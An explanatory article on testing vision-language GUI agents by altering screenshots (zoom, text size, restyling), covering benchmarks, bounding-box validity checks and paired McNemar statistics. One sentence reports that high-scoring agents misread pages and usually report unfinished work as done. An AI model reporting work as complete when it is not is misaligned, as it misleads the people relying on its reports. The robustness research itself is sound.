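# Altering screenshots to test vision-language GUI agents: zoom, text size, rendering and style

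## How GUI agents read screenshots, and why testers alter them

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. To carry out a request such as booking a train or filling in a spreadsheet, it clicks, types and scrolls, taking a new screenshot after each action. The agent is built around a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts images and text and produces text.

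The same screen can look different from one computer to the next. One user browses at 70% zoom, another prefers dark mode, and the website itself may get a new design, but the right button to press stays the same. Researchers use this to test GUI agents. They take a screenshot for which they know the right click, change how the screen looks without changing the right action, and check whether the agent still chooses it. Each such change is called a perturbation. Perturbations that change the same property, such as text size, form a family, and within a family they range in severity from barely visible to drastic.

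### One step, from screenshot to click

Many agents used to work from a text description of the screen, either a web page's HTML or the accessibility tree, an outline of the interface that operating systems keep for screen readers. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such text as often long, noisy and hard to obtain, which is why interest moved to agents that need only the screenshot. In a single step, such an agent receives a screenshot and an instruction ("click Submit") and returns a position on the screen. In some systems, a planner model breaks the user's request into small instructions, and a second model finds the positions.

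How the screenshot is processed depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, released openly in January 2025, is a good example because several models in perturbation studies are based on it.

Suppose the screenshot is full HD, 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the Submit button on it is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, with its centre at (1020, 620). The software first resizes the picture so that both sides are multiples of 28, here 1932 by 1092. The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, cuts this into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then merges every two-by-two block of patches into one token, the unit in which a language model takes its input. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the count follows from the size of the resized picture:

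tokens = (width / 28) × (height / 28) = 69 × 39 = 2,691

These tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the tokens of the instruction.

On its model card, Qwen gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 visual tokens per image. The upper limit is enough for a 4K screen, which needs about 10,500. But Qwen also suggests a tighter range, such as 256 to 1,280 tokens, to save time and memory. To fit that cap, the software shrinks the full-HD screenshot to 1316 by 728 pixels, or 1,222 tokens. The Submit button is then about 82 by 27 pixels, or a little under three tokens. No later stage of the model can recover detail lost in the shrinking. Two laboratories can therefore test "the same model" on the same screenshot but feed it different images because they chose different pixel limits.

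The model gives its answer as text. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, point out that these models process the digits of a coordinate as ordinary tokens, and that developers train them with the standard next-token prediction objective. For the Submit button, the model would write something like "(699, 418)". Those numbers refer to the shrunken picture, so the agent's software scales them back up to (1020, 620) and clicks there. The training objective doesn't measure distance on the screen, so a wrong digit counts only as a wrong token, whether it puts the click two pixels off or on the far side of the window.

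### Grounding and its benchmarks

Researchers call this skill grounding, which means finding the on-screen location of the element that an instruction refers to. The instruction may name the element, as in "click the Open button", or require the model to work out which element is meant, as in Wu and colleagues' example "delete the last file".

Scoring follows a simple rule. Annotators draw a box around the correct element, with its top-left corner at (x, y), width w and height h. A click at (a, b) is a hit if it lands in the box:

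x ≤ a ≤ x + w and y ≤ b ≤ y + h

Some models output a box instead of a point, and testers usually take its centre. Hit-or-miss scoring is crude, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because a near miss counts the same as a wild one. They therefore also measure how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. Still, hit-or-miss scoring matches actual use, since a click two pixels outside a button does not press it.

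The two most widely used benchmarks in the literature are ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2. ScreenSpot has more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs, with 1,272 instructions, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Wu and colleagues found errors in about 11% of its annotations, corrected them, and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2, which has the same number of instructions.

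ScreenSpot-Pro is a good deal harder than ScreenSpot, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) criticized for using screenshots cropped to a small region. They asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to capture whole screens during their normal work, mostly at resolutions above full HD. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, across 23 applications. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. Under the 1,280-token cap described above, it would cover less than one visual token.

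At launch the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Resolution was clearly part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues cropped the screenshot around the model's first guess and ran the model again on the crop, it scored 40.2% without further training. Cropping also removes distracting elements, so finer detail may not account for the whole gain.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, which matters when interpreting the perturbation studies because many of them test small models from 2025. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of altered web pages, tests the 7-billion-parameter models Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B. UI-TARS starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and adds training on GUI data, while GTA1 starts from UI-TARS and adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the target. All three do well on ScreenSpot-v2, but none scores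 much above 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

By late 2026, models of about the same size did far better with help at test time, such as zooming in on part of the picture. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on one such method, lists two 8-billion-parameter models above 80% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Large commercial models score higher still. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for that model without tools. *GroundingPI* (2026), which compares a small grounding model with GPT-6 Astra, reports 93.2% for Astra on the same benchmark and 97.9% on ScreenSpot-v2.

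| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8 | 27.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 42.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4 | 50.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, with zooming | – | 80.1 | *MHVF* |
| KV-Ground-8B, with test-time method | – | 80.9 | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.9 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.3 | OpenAI |
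| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 92.7 | *GroundingPI*; OpenAI |

A weakness found in a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 may well be absent from a frontier agent, so testing is needed to show whether it carries over. Even agents with high scores still misread the screen. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents score 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Agents lose the few remaining points mostly because they misread the page, and they usually report the work as done anyway.

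### What one fixed screenshot hides

ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro share a limitation that no rise in scores removes. Each pairs an instruction with one screenshot, and that screenshot never changes.

Two imaginary models could both click the Submit button from before at (1020, 620) and get the same benchmark score, even though only the first recognises the button. The second has learned from millions of training screenshots that on forms like this one, the Submit button sits a little right of centre and somewhat below the middle. Rendering the page at 70% zoom would reveal the difference. If everything simply shrinks towards the top-left corner, the button's centre moves to (714, 434) and its right edge to x = 756. The first model clicks the button in its new position, while the second clicks at (1020, 620) again and misses by more than 260 pixels.

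Wang and colleagues' main complaint about existing benchmarks is that when the scene stays fixed, they can't distinguish an agent that understands the layout from one that remembers where elements tend to appear. In the extreme case, a blind replay agent, which repeats recorded clicks without looking at the screen, hits its targets every time because the screen never changes.

This is probably less of a concern for a model that scores 93% on ScreenSpot-Pro than it would be for ScreenSpot-v2, because the targets are so small that habitually clicking in the usual region would nearly always miss. But professional programs tend to keep their toolbars in the same places, so a model could in principle have learned the layout of a specific program such as Photoshop. The annotators also switched off monitor scaling before they captured their screens, so although resolutions vary across the benchmark,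 the interfaces were never enlarged for easier reading, as many people's are. A high score is good evidence of precise grounding on screens of that kind, but little evidence of it on others.

When testers deliberately alter a screenshot, they know exactly what differs between the two versions because they changed nothing else. Live websites also provide variation, since they change all the time, and Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, runs agents on them. But testers don't control those changes. If an agent fails at a task it completed the day before, the cause might be a new colour scheme, a moved menu or an advertisement, and the tester can't tell which.

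### A remedy from robotics

The idea of varying appearances on purpose comes from robotics. Training a robot in the physical world is slow, so engineers often train its control software in a simulator. The software may then fail in a real room because it relies on the simulator's particular colours and shadows. Domain randomization, which Tobin and colleagues described in 2017, addresses this by varying textures and lighting in the simulator during training. Because the appearance keeps changing, the software has to learn whatever stays constant, such as the shape and position of an object, and may then handle a real room as another variation.

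Wang and colleagues apply the idea to screens, comparing a model trained on fixed screenshots to a robot trained in a simulator whose appearance never changes. The analogy is fair, but testers use the method for a different purpose. In training, it makes sense to vary many properties at once to keep the model from relying on accidental ones. A tester wants to know what caused a failure, and so changes one property at a time and keeps the original screenshot for comparison.

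The variations must also be ones that users encounter in practice. Wang and colleagues name browser zoom, font size preferences, dark mode and website redesigns. Zhao and colleagues start from differences between devices in operating system, theme, resolution and rendering software, any of which can blur edges or shift colours without anyone intending harm.

### Seeing, recognising, locating

A perturbation can put three different questions to a model: can it still see the target, still recognise it, and still locate it?

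Whether an agent can see a target depends on how much of it survives in the input, which smaller text, lower resolution and blur all affect. Under the 1,280-token cap, the Submit button took up a little under three visual tokens, and at 70% zoom it takes up about one and a half. Past some point a person can't read the label either, and a miss then reflects the test more than the model.

A GUI agent can fail to recognise a target even in a sharp screenshot. A dark theme or a new button style leaves the label readable and the function unchanged, but the target no longer resembles the examples from training. Wang and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model mistakes the formula bar in Google Sheets for the browser's search bar. Both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. A model that relies on shape, colour and rough position has little to distinguish them by, and a change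 of style removes some of those cues.

Testers can also change where elements appear. If they swap two buttons, both stay legible and familiar, and only their positions change. The hypothetical model that clicked from memory would fail this test, though it might pass all the others.

Wang and colleagues use a similar scheme, but their categories are an element's appearance, its function, and its spatial relation to other elements. Legibility has no category of its own, though it deserves one when a target may occupy only a token or two.

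In practice, a single change to a screenshot usually tests more than one thing. Zooming out to 70% makes the target smaller and also moves it, so a lower hit rate could mean that the model can no longer read the button or that it clicked the old location. The positions of the missed clicks can help identify the cause. Misses clustered at the target's former coordinates suggest that the model relied on a remembered position, while misses scattered just outside the shrunken button suggest that it found the button but could not click precisely enough.

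## How altered screenshots are made and checked

Testers can change how a screen looks before or after taking the screenshot. A render-level change alters the web page or app first, and the browser or operating system then draws the altered version. An image-level change alters the pixels of an existing screenshot. The choice determines what a tester can vary and how easily the test can go wrong.

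### Editing the picture or editing the page

Image-level changes are easier. Zhao and colleagues test models on noisy and low-resolution screenshots. Voxel51's *synthetic gui samples plugins*, add-ons to a program for managing image collections, make grayscale and colour-inverted copies. Such filters need no access to the program on the screen, so they work as well on a screenshot of Photoshop as on one of a web page. The tester also always knows where the target is, because a colour filter leaves the target's box unchanged and scaling the picture by a factor s turns the box (x, y, w, h) into (sx, sy, sw, sh).

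A filter can change the pixels in a screenshot, but it can't redraw the page. Inverting the colours of a shopping page gives white text on black, as dark mode would, but it also turns the product photos into negatives, which dark mode doesn't do. Shrinking a screenshot smears each thin letter stroke over neighbouring pixels, so the text gets blurry as well as small. A tester who wanted to change only the typeface would have to cut out every word and paint over the gaps.

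A render-level change avoids these problems because the browser redraws the page from its code. Text stays sharp at any size, lines can wrap differently, and buttons can move. However, the target may also move, so the tester has to find its bounding box again, and the page may break in unintended ways.

The difference is easiest to see with zoom. Take the Submit button again, 120 by 40 pixels with its centre at (1020, 620) on a full-HD screen, and suppose that its form sits in the middle of the browser window. There are at least three ways to show it at 70%:

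| Method | Text | Layout | New centre of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the screenshot | Blurred | Same | (714, 434), in a picture of 1344 by 756 |
| Scale the drawn page towards its top-left corner | Sharp | Same | (714, 434), in a picture of 1920 by 1080 |
| Set the browser's zoom to 70% | Sharp | May reflow | (1002, 434), if the form stays centred |

Real browser zoom puts the button in a different position because the browser lays out the page again. At 70% zoom, a window 1,920 pixels wide fits a layout about 2,743 pixels wide. A centred form stays centred in the wider layout, so the button moves from 60 pixels right of the middle to 42 pixels right of it, at x = 1002.

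These differences affect what the test can detect. If a model clicks a memorized position, 53% of the way across the screenshot and 57% of the way down, shrinking the whole screenshot would never reveal it, because the button keeps its relative position. Scaling the page inside a window of unchanged size would reveal it. With real browser zoom, the memorized click at x = 1020 still falls within the button's width and misses only because the button has shifted vertically.

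Reflow can also invalidate a test. At 200% zoom, the same window fits only 960 pixels' worth of page, and many websites switch to a narrow layout at about that width. A row of menu items may collapse into a single icon. The correct action is then to open the menu, so the change no longer counts as a perturbation in the sense used here.

### How GUI-Perturbed makes its variants

GUI-Perturbed, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, uses render-level changes. Its pages come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks that people carried out on real websites. The makers of Mind2Web saved each page as an archive, a single file with the page's code, styles and images, so the page doesn't change between one test and the next. A program called GUI-DR (for domain randomization) then does the following:

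1. It loads an archived page in a browser.
2. It applies one variant. For the style variant it injects a new stylesheet, the set of rules that governs colours, borders and fonts, and shuffles elements. For the "precision" variant it scales the page to 0.7. For the text-shrink variant it reduces the font sizes. It also keeps the original page, which counts as the fourth variant.
3. It finds the target's box again on the altered page.
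4. It generates two instructions, a direct one that names the target and a relational one that locates it by a landmark.
5. It takes the screenshot.

In the third step, a program can use the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements in which the browser stores a page. The browser can return the current position and size of any element in the tree, so a program that has kept track of the target can get its new coordinates after any change. This is needed even when the only change is a smaller font. Many buttons take their width from their label, so a smaller label makes them narrower, and when paragraphs need fewer lines, everything below them moves up.

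Results from the style variant should be read with some caution because it changes both the stylesheet and the order of elements. Wang, Sikka and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization for Computer Control*, say that GUI-DR "restyles, repositions, and removes" elements. If a model then misses the target, the cause may be the new colours or the model's reliance on the old order. To separate the two effects, a tester would need one variant that changes only the stylesheet and another that changes only the order.

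Shuffling can also break relational instructions. If the original instruction is "click the button above Email" and the shuffle moves the Email field to the top of the form, no button fits the instruction. Generating instructions after the shuffle solves that problem, but the new instruction may use a different landmark or direction, so the original and altered screenshots would be tested with different wording. That could affect the results, since Wang and colleagues find that their models do better with "right" than with "left" or "above". Direct instructions are safer because shuffling doesn't change a button's name.

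The software then resizes the screenshot before passing it to the model. Wang and colleagues keep Qwen's default upper token limit, so a full-HD screenshot passes through almost unchanged. Any hard-to-read text in a variant therefore comes from GUI-DR, not from a tight token limit.

### Is the 70% variant really browser zoom?

Wang and colleagues describe the precision variant as setting browser zoom to 70%, but also as "Same website, same layout, same UI elements. Just smaller." These descriptions can both be true for a page with a fixed-width column. On a modern page that adapts to the window, browser zoom would often change the layout, and only scaling the rendered page would reliably preserve it.

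The second description and the fixed factor of 0.7 suggest plain scaling. If so, the variant is a cleaner experiment than real zoom, because the elements keep their arrangement and only their size and position change. It is also a little less realistic. On a full-HD screen, the shrunken page would be 1,344 pixels wide and leave 576 pixels of the window's width empty, whereas a page often spreads into the free space when a user zooms out.

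Both plain scaling and real zoom bring more of the page into view. At 70%, a window 1,080 pixels high shows about 1,543 pixels of the page, and the extra part may contain links or advertisements that compete with the target. So a model may fail on the zoomed page because of something that wasn't in the original screenshot.

### How a faulty test becomes a model's mistake

If GUI-DR scaled the page with the Submit button but failed to update the box, the box would still run from x = 960 to 1080 and from y = 600 to 640, while the button would now run from x = 672 to 756 and from y = 420 to 448. A model that found the button and clicked its centre at (714, 434) would be scored as a miss, while one that ignored the picture and clicked at (1020, 620), as it always had, would be scored as a hit. The habit that the test was meant to expose would therefore raise the score instead of lowering it.

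A slightly misplaced box also distorts the score, and it does so more on the zoomed page. If the box sits 16 pixels too low on the original page, where the button is 40 pixels high, a click on the button's centre is 20 pixels from the edge and still falls in the box. At 70% zoom the button is 28 pixels high, so a click on its centre is only 14 pixels from the edge, and the same 16-pixel error makes it count as a miss. Equal errors in both boxes would therefore lower the hit rate on the zoomed page even if the model clicked just as accurately.

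Such errors occur in datasets of web pages. *PixelWeb* (2025) shows three kinds in WebUI, an earlier dataset with automatically extracted boxes: boxes where there is no element, several boxes for one element, and boxes shifted off their element. Timing alone can cause a shift, because if a program reads the coordinates while a banner image is still loading, the image may push the elements below it down before the screenshot is taken.

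Sometimes a target's bounding box is correct but the target isn't visible in the screenshot. New spacing rules may push the Submit button below the bottom of the image, or a restyled cookie notice may cover it. The DOM still contains the button and the browser still returns its coordinates, but nobody could tell from the screenshot where to click. Every model that relies on the screenshot fails, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the new style made the task harder.

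A program can catch many cases where an alteration leaves the target impossible to see. It can test whether the centre of the target's bounding box lies inside the screenshot, and use the browser to check whether the target is the topmost element at that point. These tests would still miss white text on a white button.

A few faulty samples can distort a result. GUI-Perturbed has 390 samples per variant, and Wang and colleagues report that 70% zoom lowers accuracy by 2 to 6 points. If a model hit the target in eight original screenshots but missed it in the zoomed versions only because those versions were faulty, its measured accuracy would drop by two points.

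Faults can also make a model look better than it is. A website's own style rules can override the stylesheet that GUI-DR injects, leaving the page almost unchanged. Shrinking fonts also has no effect on words that are part of an image, such as a logo. If the altered screenshot is nearly identical to the original, a model that clicks correctly on both will be recorded as robust even though the alteration barely tested it.

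Some failures that look like flaws in the test are real model errors. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the target is the "View Deal" button for a particular flight. On the zoomed page, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicks a "View Deal" button in an advertisement. The two buttons have the same label, but the instruction includes the flight numbers, so only one is correct. Someone has to look at the screenshot to tell this case from an ambiguous one.

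### Five checks, four variants, 390 samples

For its evaluation set, GUI-Perturbed has human reviewers inspect each candidate using five acceptance checks. A sample enters the benchmark only if all four of its variants, including the original, pass. If the restyled page is faulty, for example, the zoomed version is discarded too, even if it is good.

After filtering, 390 samples remained. Each has four screenshots and two instructions, giving 3,120 screenshot-instruction pairs per model, not counting variations in how the model is told to reason.

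Under the strict rule, every variant covers the same 390 targets, so if zoom hurts a model's performance more than smaller text does, the reason can't be that the zoom test had harder pages. Testers can also compare the result on each altered screenshot with the result on its original. Both comparisons would be weaker if each variant kept its own set of valid pages.

Rejecting altered pages that fail a check skews the sample, because a perturbation is most likely to fail where it did the most damage. A new stylesheet can easily cover a button on a crowded page with overlapping panels, while a simple page with one form will usually pass. Some of the crowded pages deserve rejection because no one could complete the task on them. Others may have been ugly but usable, and a weak model would probably struggle most on those.

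Invented numbers give an idea of how much this could matter. Imagine 500 candidates, of which 110 fail a check, half because the page is truly broken and half because a reviewer was too strict. Zoom costs the model 5 points on the 390 survivors and 20 points on the 55 pages that were usable after all. Across all usable pages, the loss is then

(390 × 5 + 55 × 20) / 445 ≈ 6.9 points

and the benchmark shows 5. The reported effect of a perturbation is therefore more likely to be too small than too large, provided the reviewers caught the truly broken pages. How big the gap is depends on how many candidates failed, on which variant and for what reason. Benchmarks that filter their samples should publish those counts, since the reviewers have to make the decisions anyway.

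The rule also lets one perturbation affect the measurement of another. A page that zooms well is still excluded from the zoom comparison if its restyled version collapsed. The 390 pages therefore all tolerate restyling, and they may well have simpler layouts and be easier to use at 70% zoom too.

Hand-checking doesn't scale to large collections. For a separate training set of 24,935 steps in eight variants, Wang and colleagues used a model, Holo2-30B-A3B, to filter GUI-DR's output. This is reasonable for training data but would be risky for a test. If a filter keeps only samples where the model's answer matches the recorded box, it discards correct boxes that the model couldn't find along with the wrong ones, leaving mostly screens that at least one model already handles.

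The filter doesn't guarantee that a valid variant is realistic. Wang and colleagues admit that some of their variants don't look like anything a real website would publish. They argue that a model that fails when the colours change was relying on colour, whether or not any designer would choose those colours. This argument is reasonable for finding out what a model relies on, but the resulting hit rate doesn't predict how often the model will fail on ordinary websites.

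### Other ways to make a variant

Other methods are less likely to produce broken screens. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, restyle a single item on a saved shopping, travel or news page without changing its HTML, so the item's wording is the same in every version. They still have to track the item's box, particularly because their agents scroll and give each click as a position in the visible part of the page.

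For *OpenApps* (2025), Ullrich, Su and colleagues wrote six simple apps whose colours, fonts and contents testers set in configuration files. They judge success from the app's internal data, such as whether the calendar now contains the right event, so the check doesn't rely on a box that could be misplaced. An unusable combination of settings could still make a task impossible, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which rates agent benchmarks on several criteria, points out that OpenApps has no separate automated step for validating its tasks.

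On phones, testers can use the device's own settings. According to Ullrich and colleagues, B-MoCA, a 2024 benchmark that runs on an Android emulator, randomizes the device's configuration. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) change only the content. They fill apps with posts and other items that suit an imaginary user, and each app's original interface displays them. The app could really produce these screens, but the tester can't vary anything the app keeps fixed.

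Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, use a method that takes more work but gives them more freedom. For web pages, they inject code into saved copies after removing the security rules that would block it. For phones, they edit the source code of open-source Android apps and compile a separate version for each disturbance. They then inspect representative examples to check that the disturbance looks as intended, that it appears every time, since a change can silently fail to take effect, and that the task still works.

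Before testing any agents at full scale, they also had people carry out a sample of the disturbed tasks. The participants finished all of them within the ten steps the agents would get. This is better evidence that a test is fair than inspecting boxes and stylesheets, because it shows directly that the altered screen still contains what a user needs. But it is slow, which is probably why they used only a sample.

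## Measuring the effect of a perturbation

Once an altered screenshot has passed its checks, the tester gives the model the same instruction twice, once with the original and once with the altered version. The two clicks form a matched pair. Each click is a hit or a miss, so a pair can turn out in four ways:

| | Hit on the altered page | Miss on the altered page |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit on the original** | *a*: no change | *b*: degraded |
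| **Miss on the original** | *c*: improved | *d*: no change |

Pairing keeps differences between pages, such as how crowded they are, out of the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason as a formula. He has two models answering the same questions in mind, but it holds equally for two versions of a screen:

Var(original − altered) = Var(original) + Var(altered) − 2 Cov(original, altered)

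The more the two versions agree on which pages are easy, the larger the covariance and the smaller the random error in the difference.

### From four counts to a significance test

Wang and colleagues report three quantities for GUI-Perturbed. With n = a + b + c + d pairs, they are:

- **Hit rate:** (a + b) / n on the original pages and (a + c) / n on the altered ones
- **Flip rate:** (b + c) / n
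- **Net change:** (b − c) / n, which is positive when the model gets worse

In an invented example, a model is tested on 390 pages. It hits the target on both versions of 290 pages (a), only the original of 40 (b), only the altered version of 20 (c) and neither version of 40 (d). It therefore hits 330 originals (84.6%) and 310 altered pages (79.5%). The flip rate is 60/390, or 15.4%, and the net change is a drop of 20/390, or 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. If the original and altered screenshots came from separate sets of pages, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the tester would need nearly twice as many pages to get the same precision.

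McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the pairs that flipped. If the perturbation did no harm on balance, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and 60 flips would split roughly 30 to 30. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the statistic is

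χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 60 ≈ 6.0

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.014. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 only about 1.4% of the time, and researchers usually call anything below 5% significant. For fewer than 25 flips the formula is too rough, so Wang and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

They also measured how far each click landed from the centre of the target, relative to the target's size. In principle this separates near misses from far ones, but they found no trends beyond those already visible in the hit and flip rates.

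### Three models, sixteen conditions

Wang and colleagues test three models on all four versions of each page, with both kinds of instruction. In each case, the model answers once immediately and once after writing a short plan, which makes sixteen conditions per model. They compare each altered version with its original, which gives four comparisons per model for each perturbation, or twelve in total, each covering 390 pairs.

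UI-TARS builds on Qwen2.5-VL, and GTA1 builds on UI-TARS, so Wang and colleagues attribute any difference between the three to later training. The prompts also differ, which makes that claim a little too strong. Qwen2.5-VL is prompted to call a tool, UI-TARS to write an action command, and GTA1 to give only coordinates. GTA1 also has no reasoning format of its own, so it uses one adapted from UI-TARS.

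Each training recipe is also represented by a single model, so a difference between recipes could come from the random seed. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model several times with different seeds, and its ScreenSpot-v2 score moved by up to 2.6 points. When they compared two reward rules with McNemar's test, one rule did significantly better with one seed (p = 0.03) and the other did significantly better with another (p = 0.02). The test can show that two particular models differ, which isn't enough to establish that one training method is better.

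### Relational instructions cost far more than visual changes

The largest effect in GUI-Perturbed has nothing to do with how the page looks. On the original pages, the models do well when the instruction names the target and much worse when it gives only a landmark and a direction. The hit rates below are averages over the two reasoning modes:

| Model | Direct (%) | Relational (%) | Loss (points) | Largest loss from any visual change (points) |
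|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 | 41.9 | 4.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 | 56.0 | 6.2 |

Each relational loss is at least three times the largest visual loss, and sampling error can't explain gaps of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand spatial relations.

Part of the loss may simply come from not naming the target. "Click the Submit button" includes a word that is usually printed on the target, whereas the word in "Click the button above Email" is printed on something else, so the model has to work out a direction without its best clue. Some relational instructions may also be ambiguous. GUI-DR uses the interactive element closest to the target as the landmark, but another button above Email could be closer to Email than the target is. Reviewers rejected ambiguous instructions, though the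 points they checked (matching text, matching element type, no duplicate targets) suit direct instructions better. Having people follow the same relational instructions would show how much of the loss is due to the models rather than the instructions.

UI-TARS does worse than Qwen2.5-VL here despite its extra training on interfaces. Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised training on GUI data damages spatial reasoning, and that the reinforcement learning in GTA1 repairs it. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking in an independent test. It used elements on 100 Windows screens, each with about 17 descriptions based on appearance, position and surroundings. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 20.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 41.2%. Jandial and colleagues added visual details where position alone didn't single out the element,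 so their instructions often included clues that GUI-Perturbed's relational instructions lack. The weakness in UI-TARS therefore seems to be narrower than "spatial reasoning", and testing the theory about supervised training would require more than one model per training recipe.

Ordinary rewording does little harm. With misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases of the clearest descriptions, the same two models missed only 2.5% and 4.8% of the time. Accuracy depends mostly on which clue the instruction gives, and newer small models are still sensitive to the clue or the phrasing. *BiGrounder* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B four instructions for each target. The share of targets it hit at least once was 17.4 points higher than the share it hit all four times, and further training reduced the gap only to 14.8 points.

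If shuffling a page also changes the landmark in a relational instruction, the new wording could affect the hit rate more than the new colours do.

### Written reasoning has mixed effects

Wang and colleagues find that having a model write out its reasoning can mislead it on direct instructions, which need no deliberation. It helps Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS on relational instructions, presumably because they can find the landmark first and then look in the right direction. UI-TARS scores 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones when it answers immediately, and 48.7 points lower when it reasons first.

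GTA1 does worse with reasoning in every condition. On relational instructions, it hits the target on 63.1% of the original pages with reasoning. Its average over both modes is 65.8%, so it must hit about 68.5% without reasoning. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is reinforcement learning itself or GTA1's training on answers containing only coordinates. The borrowed prompt could also be the cause, because a model may do badly with a format it has never seen, regardless of how well it reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning harmful.

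### What the wrong clicks look like

Wang and colleagues also looked at individual failures and sorted them into eight types:

| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Click region error | Picks the right element ("Done") but clicks the wrong part of the screen for it |
| Location hallucination | Describes correctly where "Notifications" is in the sidebar, then gives coordinates somewhere else |
| Spatial reasoning error | Asked for the link left of "Side effects", clicks one on the right |
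| Goal hallucination | Asked for the button above a date, decides that the user wants to save an activity to their favourites |
| Instruction misinterpretation | Asked to click "Egypt", goes for the dropdown arrow next to it |
| Text matching bias | Asked for the "First Name" box, clicks the words "First Name" above it |
| Visual confusion | Takes a pale button for a search box |
| Reasoning drift | Writes that the Verizon image is at the bottom, then clicks an unrelated image at the bottom |

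They call the first three, the spatial failures, the most common, but the examples were selected qualitatively, so they can't give reliable proportions. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. In the "Side effects" case, the model correctly names the link on the left, "Interactions", before clicking on the wrong side, so the error could equally be classed as location hallucination.

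The "First Name" click may not be a failure, because on many web forms clicking a label puts the cursor in its field, which is what the user wanted. Yuan and colleagues measured how often clicks outside the correct box still work by carrying out models' clicks on two working websites. Of the GTA1-7B clicks that landed outside the correct box, 19.9% on a code-hosting site and 38.1% in an online shop had exactly the same effect as a click on the target. Usually the model had clicked a second link to the same page, or a label.

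This affects flip counts as well as hit rates. If a model clicks a product's title on the original page and its picture on the altered one, the pair counts as a flip even though both clicks open the same product. GUI-Perturbed's rule against duplicate targets should remove many such cases, but probably not all.

### How many flips can leave accuracy unchanged

Suppose a second invented model also has 60 flips in 390 pairs, but with b = 31 and c = 29. Its flip rate is also 15.4%, while the net change in its hit rate is only half a percentage point and χ² is about 0.02.

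Researchers have seen the same pattern in text models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares language models with compressed copies of themselves and finds that accuracy usually changes by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers, and in some cases 13.6%, flip between right and wrong.

Altering a page can sometimes help, probably because on some pages the model has only a slight preference between two places to click, and any small change can reverse it. The model's original choice was right on some of those pages and wrong on others, so a change can correct errors as well as cause them. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which studies small technical changes to how text models run, supports this explanation. About 70% of the flips came from the tenth of the questions on which the model's first and second choices of token were closest.

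Adding up all twelve comparisons for each perturbation in GUI-Perturbed gives 4,680 pairs:

| Perturbation | Degraded (b) | Improved (c) | Flip rate | Net change (points) | McNemar p, if all pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | < 0.001 |
| Style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Text shrink | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0.14 |

Changing the zoom and changing the style flip almost the same number of clicks between correct and incorrect. Two thirds of the zoom flips are from correct to incorrect, while the style flips are split nearly evenly between the two directions.

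The style change turned about 12% of hits into misses and about 22% of misses into hits. The numbers of changed hits and changed misses still balanced because the models hit the target on about 69% of the original pages, which left more than twice as many hits to lose as misses to recover. For GTA1 on direct instructions, the published rates imply that more than half of the misses became hits. A single miss is therefore poor evidence that a model can't find an element, and a test that reports only new misses makes a perturbation look more harmful than it is.

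### Pooled counts overstate the evidence

Wang and colleagues describe the net effect of the style change as indistinguishable from zero. Only one of the twelve separate comparisons is significant, although the pooled p-value is 0.03.

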